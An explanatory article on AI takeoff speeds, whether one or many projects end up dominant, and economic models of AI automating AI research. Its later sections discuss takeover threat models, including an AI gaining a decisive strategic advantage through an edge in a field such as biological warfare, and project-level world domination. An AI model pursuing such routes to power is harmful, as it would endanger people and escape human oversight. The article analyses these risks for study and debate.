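# Slow AI takeoff with one or many leading projects, and the effect of AI on AI research

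## Takeoff, competing projects and how the question arose

In discussions of the future of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The research group AI Impacts describes it as AI's change from a small force in the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers take the possibility of takeoff seriously because designing AI systems is intellectual work. Once AI systems can do most of that work, each generation can help build the next, and progress that began gradually may become very fast.

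People who expect such a period disagree about how abruptly it would come and whether it would leave power with one project that nobody can resist or with several that keep each other in check. These questions are only loosely related, but for a long time most writers treated them as nearly the same, expecting a single winner from a sudden takeoff and many competitors from a gradual one. Much of the later argument concerns cases that don't fit this pattern.

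### What makes a takeoff slow

There is no agreed length for a "slow" takeoff. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes to days. In "Takeoff speeds" (2018), Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend), instead called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. His test has become the usual reference point.

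An economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it must grow at about 19% a year, and to double in one year it must grow by 100%. For a takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling begins, so growth during that one year doesn't count toward the four-year doubling. Suppose output grows by 10, 15, 25 and 30% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. The first four years multiply output by 2.06, so the takeoff is slow. If output instead grows by 5, 10, 20 and 40% before doubling in the fifth year, the first four years multiply it by only 1.94. That takeoff narrowly fails to count as slow, even though people would have had years of warning.

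A slow takeoff in this sense is therefore not leisurely, as CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes in its textbook. Christiano himself said that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*, because weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones arrive.

The test measures economic output, which is an imperfect proxy for AI progress. A LessWrong post, *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, describes an economy split into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. AI can improve steadily for years while its share of the economy stays small, and noticeably affect total output only when it is close to transforming everything. The economy would then fail the test even though the technology had developed gradually.

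Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange in which he went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage. He argued that regulation and slow adoption limit new technology's effect on output. He therefore expected world output to stay near its trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass those obstacles ended the trend abruptly. For example, he said that an AI that cut vaccine design time from a day to an hour would change little, because design time no longer limits how soon people get a vaccine.

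Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, avoids part of this problem by measuring what AI *could* do. He measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

Behind these rival measures lie three properties that people often run together:

- **The speed of the fastest phase**: how long the steepest part of the climb takes.
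- **The length of the run-up**: for how long weaker AI systems visibly change the world before that phase.
- **Continuity**: whether ability passes through the intermediate levels or jumps over them.

A takeoff can have a long run-up and be continuous, yet still finish very fast. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains why. Early AI coding tools speed up AI research a little, later systems speed it up more, and near-human systems do the vast majority of it. The early stages therefore take slightly less time than one would naively expect, and the late stages take much less.

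Gradual progress can also precede a fast takeoff. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of research notes, describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually until it is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then crosses a threshold and improves rapidly. The same page quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that any fast takeoff would probably happen in a world already far into a slow one.

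Continuity also doesn't guarantee gentle effects. Yudkowsky granted that some precursor always exists, but wrote that the almost critical pile before the first critical nuclear pile in Chicago existed only one hour earlier, and that earlier experiments had produced little net power.

So "slow takeoff" is most useful as a name for a takeoff with a long run-up of visible, continuous change before the fastest phase, whatever the speed of that phase turns out to be. A fast takeoff is one in which the decisive change takes days to months with little run-up. ("Soft" and "hard" takeoff are older names for much the same contrast.)

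### One pole or many

An outcome is *unipolar* if one project, state or AI system becomes so powerful that all the others together could not resist it. It is *multipolar* if several keep comparable power.

The usual route to a unipolar outcome is what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The size of the lead required depends on the leader's rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today. Sotala adds that a hard takeoff would be sufficient but not necessary for such an advantage, since an AI might need only a modest edge in one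 critical field.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage need not use it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, imagines a human project that could take over the world but chooses not to, and instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines his other term, *singleton*, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful AI, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. It "need not be monolithic" and may contain a great variety of agents with different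 goals, as a liberal state does.

Because of this breadth, a singleton could arise without anyone winning an AI race, a possibility that discussions of such races tend to miss. A project with a decisive lead could create a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up. But states of comparable strength could also create one by agreement, perhaps after a catastrophe, in the way that the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

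Whether a takeoff has one leader or many depends on what is being counted. Kokotajlo writes of a "nation/project/AI" that might pull ahead, and each of these can give a different count. Ten companies in one country are ten poles if one counts developers, but perhaps a single pole if one counts states and the government can commandeer the companies. A developer that runs a million copies of one model is one pole among developers, but the copies may count as a million poles among AI systems if they act on separate goals, or as one if they share a goal and coordinate. Two rival firms that rent the same model from a supplier are separate competitors, but they are staffed by what may amount to one AI. An argument that competition between companies will keep any one company in check therefore does not by itself show that competition between AI systems will keep AI in check.

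### From Good to Christiano

The idea that AI could improve AI is older than any system able to do it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good considered a machine that could far surpass any human at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good described the *first* ultraintelligent machine as the last invention that people need ever make. He didn't discuss in that passage what would happen if a second one were built soon afterwards.

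Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated that gap in late 2008 in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and repeats the cycle until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AI minds doing the same thing would be any more plausible.

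Yudkowsky thought that AI differed in how directly the output of the process becomes its input, which he called "recursivity". The exchange also produced a list of conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. For example, the gap widens when prior wins help a firm to win again, and narrows when leaks let others copy it. Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a title for the list, and the phrase also describes the whole debate, which is about whether the acceleration happens inside one project or across the economy.

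Hanson expected a gradual takeoff driven by many projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which recounts the history of the debate, compares the takeoff he expected to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider audience in 2014 and gave the discussion its vocabulary. It covered, in order, the speed of takeoff, the front-runner's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and how that advantage could lead to a singleton.

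Christiano's 2018 essay then changed the focus of the debate. He agreed that a superintelligent AI would be overwhelmingly powerful, but argued that the disagreement was mainly about what happens before anyone has one. If a slightly worse AI comes first and is almost as useful, the strongest system enters a world that its predecessors have already transformed, and its builders face rivals with systems nearly as good. When he announced the essay, Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand the core intuitions behind fast takeoff, and he suspected that his list of arguments for it had missed them or put them badly. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that an AI with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect, just as chimpanzees share most of a human brain's design but have built no nuclear plants.

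### Why speed and number went together

The argument that a fast takeoff would produce one winner depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lag, which is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the lag is three months. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it in three days, the leader finishes long before the follower starts, and there is no time to copy, steal or form an alliance. If the same climb takes ten years, a follower three months behind has nearly the same technology throughout. There is also time for trade and espionage to spread what the leader learns, and for weaker parties to combine against it.

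By 2013 the pairing of gradual takeoff with many projects was familiar enough to be stated in one sentence. Econlib (2013), a post on an economics site, announced the book of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and sided with Hanson, predicting that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come in a "gradual and decentralized manner", without a sudden leap that gave the first mover a dramatic advantage.

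But the comparison depends on both quantities, and either can vary without the other. The lag might be three hours, or three years. And because a slow takeoff can end in a very fast phase, a lag that meant little at the start may mean a great deal near the end. All four combinations are possible:

| | One dominant power | Several comparable powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | One laboratory's AI improves itself over a weekend, and by Monday no government or rival can resist it. | Three laboratories apply the same published discovery in the same week, and each ends up with an AI strong enough to deter the others. |
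| **Slow takeoff** | After years of visible acceleration the leading project, which has kept its discoveries secret, turns a lead of some months into control of the world, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. | AI spreads through the world economy as steam power did, and several states and companies stay close enough to check one another. |

The scenario in the lower left cell has drawn the most attention because it removes the reassurance people took from expecting a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo gave a 30% or greater chance that a project would gain the *ability* to dominate, even in a future that resembles the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. The scenario in the upper right cell has had fewer advocates. It requires either that the leading projects be nearly tied or that the crucial idea spread very quickly.

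### What "aligned with human values" can mean

Whether one power or many would be better for humanity depends on what those powers want. The word *aligned* can confuse this question because it has two senses. In the narrow sense, an AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its principals intend. A principal is anyone with the authority to direct the system, such as a developer, customer or government. In the wide sense, an AI is aligned with human values if what it does is good for humanity at large.

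An AI can easily be aligned in one sense and not the other. One that faithfully obeys a dictator is aligned in the narrow sense but a disaster in the wide one. An AI that refused its developer's order to help seize a country would fail the narrow standard while serving most people's interests. It helps to use "aligned" only for the narrow sense and to ask separately whether the principals serve anyone but themselves.

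How much power an AI has is a separate question from how it uses that power. In the 2008 debate, Hanson at first used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's final values and behaviour, and that a mind more powerful than any other could still leave people alive and free. Hanson then reworded his sentence. Bostrom also held that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but that when one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

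With the terms apart, three questions divide the people who have written on the subject:

- **How strong is the feedback?** AI systems that do AI research make progress faster, but the remaining problems may also get harder, and the balance between the two decides whether the acceleration sustains itself or fades.
- **Do leads grow?** A front-runner whose better AI does better research might pull steadily away, or leaks, imitation and rival investment might keep closing the gap.
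- **Does competition help or harm?** Rivalry may push developers to skip precautions that each of them would prefer to take, and it may also be the only thing that stops one developer, or one AI, from imposing its will on everyone else.

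## How AI research done by AI turns gradual progress into rapid progress

AI researchers read earlier work, think of ideas, write code, run experiments, look at the results and decide what to try next. AI systems can take over these steps one by one, a process many writers call recursive self-improvement. As they do, research speeds up, a little at first and a great deal near the end.

### When AI does part of the work

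Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, and AI becomes able to do 50 days' worth of that work instantly. The project now takes 50 days, so research runs twice as fast. If AI can do 90 days' worth, the project takes ten days and research runs ten times as fast. In general, if AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research runs 1/(1−f) times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research compared with people alone |
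|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The step from 0 to 10% raises the speed by about 11%. The slightly smaller step from 90 to 99% multiplies it by ten.

Faster research also makes the next piece of automation arrive sooner. Suppose that, at the original human pace, AI would take over another ten percentage points of the work each year, finishing in ten years. If each gain in speed also accelerates the remaining automation, the first 50 points take three years and nine months, the next 40 take 14 months, and the last ten take 18 days. Research would only have doubled in speed after nearly four years, yet full automation would be just 15 months away. In reality, the final stage would probably take longer, because the last steps are likely to be the hardest to automate.

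The formula holds only under strong assumptions. First, f must be a share of working time. If coding takes up a fifth of a team's time, an AI that instantly writes 90% of the code makes research 1.2 times as fast, not ten times. Second, every step must be necessary, so that doing more of one can't make up for doing less of another. Third, the people whose work AI takes over must move to the remaining steps. Fourth, there must be enough AI labour to do its share without delay.

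*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. In its model, people move to the tasks that AI cannot do, and a parameter sets how well tasks can substitute for one another. If they can't substitute at all, research can speed up by at most a factor of 1/(1−f), as in the table. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli thinks realistic, the limit is about 6 times the human pace when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%.

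But research approaches these limits only if AI labour is abundant. In the simple case without substitution, a tenfold speed-up requires nine times as much AI labour as the human team provides. If a developer's chips can run only as many AI researchers as it has human ones, research at most doubles in speed, however many tasks AI can do. So AI must become able to do more kinds of task, and each chip must deliver more research. If AI can't do more kinds of task, the additional AI researchers have to wait for people to do the remaining ones, and if each chip doesn't deliver more research, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

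Progress can therefore keep accelerating even if AI never takes over the last human task. In Tadepalli's model, this happens if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the limit that the remaining human tasks impose.

This changes if the remaining time goes to experiments rather than people. Suppose that 50 of the project's 100 days are spent waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that did everything else instantly would only double the speed of research. Reassigning people doesn't help, because a training run doesn't finish sooner when more people are waiting for it. A better AI would speed research up further only if it could learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, write code that runs faster, or help make faster chips.

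### When AI does all of it

Once AI can do every step, what matters is no longer how much human work is left but how fast the AI workforce grows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the effective research labour of people and AI systems combined. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. It is 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the pace, and below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of software quality is A^(−β) × E^λ, so if β is 1 and E stays the same,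 each doubling of A halves the growth rate.

A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress. Chan and colleagues note that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers over time to keep improving at the same rate.

Automation changes this because the researchers now run on the software they are improving. Chan and colleagues assume that E = kA, where k is a constant, so doubling the quality of the software doubles the research labour. This is close to true by definition if better software means that each AI researcher needs half as much computing, since the same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers. The assumption is less secure if better software instead means more capable AI systems. Halving the computing needed to train a system of a given ability would then have to make the AI workforce worth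 twice as many researchers, and Chan and colleagues concede that it may not.

Putting kA in place of E gives dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c is simply k^λ. Dividing by A again gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises or falls as software improves depending on whether λ is larger or smaller than β, which researchers usually express with the ratio r = λ/β, the *returns to research effort*. If r is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel, and software improves by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each further percentage gain takes longer than the last.

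I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from automation of this kind. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and object that full automation gives no lasting acceleration if r is below 1.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the number of *tokens*, or short pieces of words, that one developer's chips can generate. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research skills, AI systems used on average about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily output by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The tokens needed per working day could be ten times higher or lower, so they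 give a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate depends on AI systems that can do expert research and cost no more to run than today's. It also counts all of a developer's capacity for running AI, including the capacity that now serves its customers. It does not cover how well so many researchers could work together.

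### Ten times as fast after 17 months

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. With these averages, r is about 1.39, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include values below 1.

The difference λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. For the first doubling they take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone halve the computing needed to train a system of given ability. The later doublings then take about 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.5 months, and so on down to about two weeks for the ninth. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. Nine of them take 17 months:

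4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17

By then, progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks, and the software would need 1/512 of the computing to get the same result. Four of the nine doublings in efficiency would have come in about the last three months.

The 17 months begin when AI research is fully automated. The example starts from today's rate of progress, so it leaves out any sudden jump that the arrival of millions of AI researchers might cause. It also leaves out limits on computing and data.

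The timing is less robust than the condition on r. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them. The λ value of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain below double. Halving λ and β, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r unchanged but lengthens the calculated time from 17 months to about 32.

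### Faster than exponential, but not infinite

If the doublings in the example kept shortening at the same rate, infinitely many of them would fit into about 19 months. Software quality would then become infinite less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. On a graph, the curve would rise towards a vertical line that it never crosses. Mathematicians call this line a vertical asymptote, and many writers on AI call it a singularity.

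Few, if any, people who use such equations expect anything real to become infinite. They expect the equations to describe growth for a while and then fail. But whether growth follows this pattern at all affects what happens before that point, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such growth is harder to get than the usual equations suggest.

Ord also uses the symbol r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β rather than the ratio λ/β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is. In the example from Chan and colleagues, both are about 1.39 because β is so close to 1, but in general they differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

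If the rate of improvement is a fixed power of A, as in the equation above, A either grows exponentially or more slowly, or reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this results from the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A·log A instead, A grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. For example, A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million in equal periods, with the number of zeros doubling each time. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A never reaches infinity. Ord thinks such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another.

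Taken alone, this would be a special case. Ord's more important argument is that AI improves in steps rather than continuously. Each system helps to build the next, and each step takes some time, which Ord calls the *generation time*. If the generation time never falls below one month, there can be at most 12 generations in a year. Each adds a finite improvement, so the year's total is also finite, however large the improvements become.

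An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The improvement in each generation doesn't need to grow for this to happen. It can even shrink, as long as the sum of all the improvements has no upper limit.

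The doubling time can fall towards zero even if every generation takes three months, as long as each generation brings a larger improvement than the one before. In the 17-month example, the last few doublings would then happen within a single generation. Progress would come in a few very large steps, and a project one generation behind could be several doublings behind.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times close to zero. Some loops are already short, because an AI can rewrite the software around itself, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But repeatedly changing such a small part of the system soon stops producing improvements. A loop that involves finding better ways to train a large model takes months, and one that involves a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

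In the course Ord finds plausible, growth is at first steadily exponential, at the speed of human research. Growth accelerates as AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can fall no further, growth settles at a new and much faster exponential rate, then levels off as the room for improvement runs out. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year, with many of the same dangers.

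Rising growth rates therefore don't show that an asymptote is coming. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time.

### Slower loops through chips and revenue

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on by helping to design better chips, helping to make more of them, and earning the money to pay for them. These feedback loops are slower. A developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues note, but a better chip needs factories and data centres that take years to build.

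The slower loops may be more dependable. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, by the research organisation Forethought, gives rough odds of 50% that the software loop alone could keep progress accelerating, 65% that better chip technology alone could, and 80% that producing more chips alone could.

This order fits a general difference between research and production. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a company with twice the factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. Repeating the same research adds hardly anything, because discovering an algorithm twice is worth no more than discovering it once. So the loop through chip production can grow to some extent by repetition, while the software loop always needs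 new ideas.

Revenue creates a separate feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which the developer spends on chips for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers, and this makes its AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole economy, where AI raises total output and part of the extra output pays for more computing and data. The loop can work for a single firm long before AI visibly affects national output, because one firm can buy many more chips without raising their price much. Cunningham and colleagues think the single-firm loop is already operating.

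Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by finding the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in input at each step, then multiplying these figures together. They then add up the loops on a scale where a total above 1 means that progress accelerates by itself. Suppose the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the loop through revenue and chips has a strength of 0.4. Neither is enough alone, but together they reach 1.1. However, acceleration that depends on the second loop can't go much faster than people or robots can build chip factories and data centres.

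In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors. It reaches a singularity, the date at which their equations run to infinity, within six years. Ord's doubts about asymptotes therefore apply to this result. Still, it suggests that a small amount of automation outside software can matter a good deal, because research in one sector helps the others.

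### Growth spurts

AI will probably help with some parts of building AI systems more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a *growth spurt*, a period of acceleration that looks self-sustaining but then ends.

Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI systems doing research can improve only the later stage. If they make it ten times as efficient, the total computing falls from 100 units to 55, and training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If they make it infinitely efficient, the total falls to 50 units, and training as a whole becomes twice as efficient. At first, making the later stage 1% more efficient makes training as a whole about 0.5% more efficient. Once the later stage is ten times as efficient, another 1% adds less than 0.1%, because the earlier stage now uses about nine-tenths of the computing.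 Rapid progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the earlier stage as well.

A spurt can also end because the thing AI is improving is already near its limit. If code uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its own results using few resources, such as when making existing models run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of models, where checking an idea takes many resources. If they are right, early measurements of acceleration will come mainly from the parts of research that are easiest to speed up, and will be a poor guide to how long the acceleration lasts.

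The same difference could limit an acceleration to a few kinds of work. AI might improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and optimising algorithms, which is all the software loop needs, but much more slowly at the less tidy work that makes up most of the economy. Christiano's test of a slow takeoff might then not detect the acceleration at all.

### Bottlenecks

The equation for full automation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find (β) and researchers duplicating one another's work (λ), both of which slow progress. Other constraints could slow the loop even if the calculated r is above 1.

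The last tasks that need humans are one bottleneck. If AI lacks research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, a developer may have millions of AI researchers but only a few hundred people to tell them what to work on. The limit of 1/(1−f) on the speedup then applies again.

Computing could also run short. A developer has to divide its chips between running AI researchers, running their experiments and training new models, and the number of chips stays roughly fixed during a software-driven acceleration. How much this matters depends on how large an experiment has to be. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing as the largest training run. More efficient algorithms then make the largest run more powerful but don't reduce the computing an experiment needs, so the number of useful experiments stays the same while the number of AI researchers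 multiplies. The constraint is much looser if small experiments continue to be informative, or if AI learns to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

Some improvements may not work without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms raise an AI's ability only up to a limit set by the computing power available for training, so on a fixed stock of chips, ability eventually stops rising. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for why recent algorithms have worked best at large scale. Researchers have had more computing power every year, so they have looked for ideas that use it. AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips might look for, and find, ideas that suit small training runs.

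Data could also run short. The amount of text people have written is limited, and they may struggle to produce useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answer within seconds, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory experiments.

The time it takes to train a model is a separate constraint from the number of chips. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, and that the steps within a run must happen in order. More chips let a developer do more runs at once, but they don't necessarily make a single run finish sooner. Developers can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

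Rapid progress also requires that many researchers be able to work on a problem at once. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. Productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join the team, because somebody has to find an improvement, put it in place and test it before the next round can begin. The standard equation has no such limit, so it allows progress to be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers.

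In Trammell's version, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. If these means improve as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate but does not make it keep rising.

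AIs that do research have some advantages over human researchers. Copies of one model can start with the same knowledge and share all their notes, so a new copy doesn't need years of training. But the copies also share blind spots, so a million of them may try the same wrong idea.

Even if none of these constraints stops the loop, r must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits how much any computer can do. Ord lists several lower ceilings at which progress might stop earlier, such as the best that silicon chips can do, the best that any neural network can do, and the most that can be learned from the available data. Progress might also stop because of some limitation in the AI that started the process. Two projects that each went through an intelligence explosion might then end up at different levels.

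## The case that one project ends up dominant

The oldest argument for a single winner depends on how long the takeoff lasts relative to the lag between the leading projects. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that a machine reaching strong superintelligence only months before any other might have enough time to stop its rivals and establish a singleton.

Bostrom used past races for strategic technologies to estimate the likely lag. In those races, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind the leader. The Soviet Union tested a fission bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The United States put a satellite into orbit in January 1958, four months after the Soviet Union, and sent an astronaut into space in May 1961, three weeks after Yuri Gagarin's flight.

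A takeoff of a few days would be shorter than any of these gaps. Bostrom's moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years, is about as long as the gaps, so it could leave either one project or several in front. On this comparison alone, a slow takeoff should have no single winner.

A lead in technology also isn't enough to make a project powerful, because the project may be tiny compared with the world it would have to dominate. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace, participants considered a team with a billion-dollar budget, which would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. One participant objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could dominate a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave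 the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that after a 1,000-fold gain it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

He saw one way around this. If AI research abruptly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this unlikely, since the change would have to surprise everyone else.

### An advantage in one field

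In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala argues that an AI might need an edge in only one field, such as biological warfare, as long as its ability to attack there exceeds people's ability to defend. Attackers have a built-in advantage here, because a defender must stop every attack. If that advantage is large enough, it hardly matters how far beyond human level AI can eventually go.

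Sotala adds two conditions. An AI that runs on electricity from power stations staffed by people would lose its power supply if it destroyed the economy before it could run the stations itself. This dependence protects people less as they automate their infrastructure for their own reasons. The AI's values also matter. An AI that wants to keep people alive needs subtler methods, and so more ability to win, than one that cares nothing for them and can use crude and destructive methods.

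The argument makes a stronger case that a slow takeoff can end in disaster than that one project would end up in charge. If attack is that much easier than defence, a second project a few months behind will soon have the same weapon. The leader then has a strong reason to strike early, but its position isn't secure.

### The Industrial Revolution, run faster

Kokotajlo granted that growth would be continuous and that many projects would compete, as believers in a multipolar takeoff usually expect, in something like an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He argued that one project could still get far enough ahead to dominate.

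Kokotajlo began with how much power a technological lead gives. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 400 points above another's wins about 90% of the time, and he applied the same scale to war. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have outrated the entire world of 1910 by about 400 points, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. One of his examples is warships. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. In practice no state got 30 years ahead of all the others, so a few leading powers kept each other in check.

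Kokotajlo then adjusted the length of the lead for faster technological progress. If technology advances ten times as fast, three years bring as much change as 30 did before, and at 100 times the speed, 0.3 years do. A lead of between 0.3 and 3 years could therefore give a project a decisive strategic advantage, and leads of that length are not unusual.

Kokotajlo argued that one project can come to dominate without out-researching the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project either publishes a discovery, so that every project can use it, or keeps it for its own use. The project with the largest private stock then has the most discoveries to work with, even if its rivals together make far more. It also adds to that stock slightly faster than the next project adds to its own, so the gap grows.

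The leader would have to keep its secrets and stay solvent for several years. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, which would still depend on people working in ordinary companies and governments. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to hoard the inventions of the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. As for money, DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it.

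In Kokotajlo's example, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. The front-runner is a year ahead, but leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which implies a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. At the speed-up he started from, 10 to 100 times, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, most of which is below or not far above his own 30-year mark.

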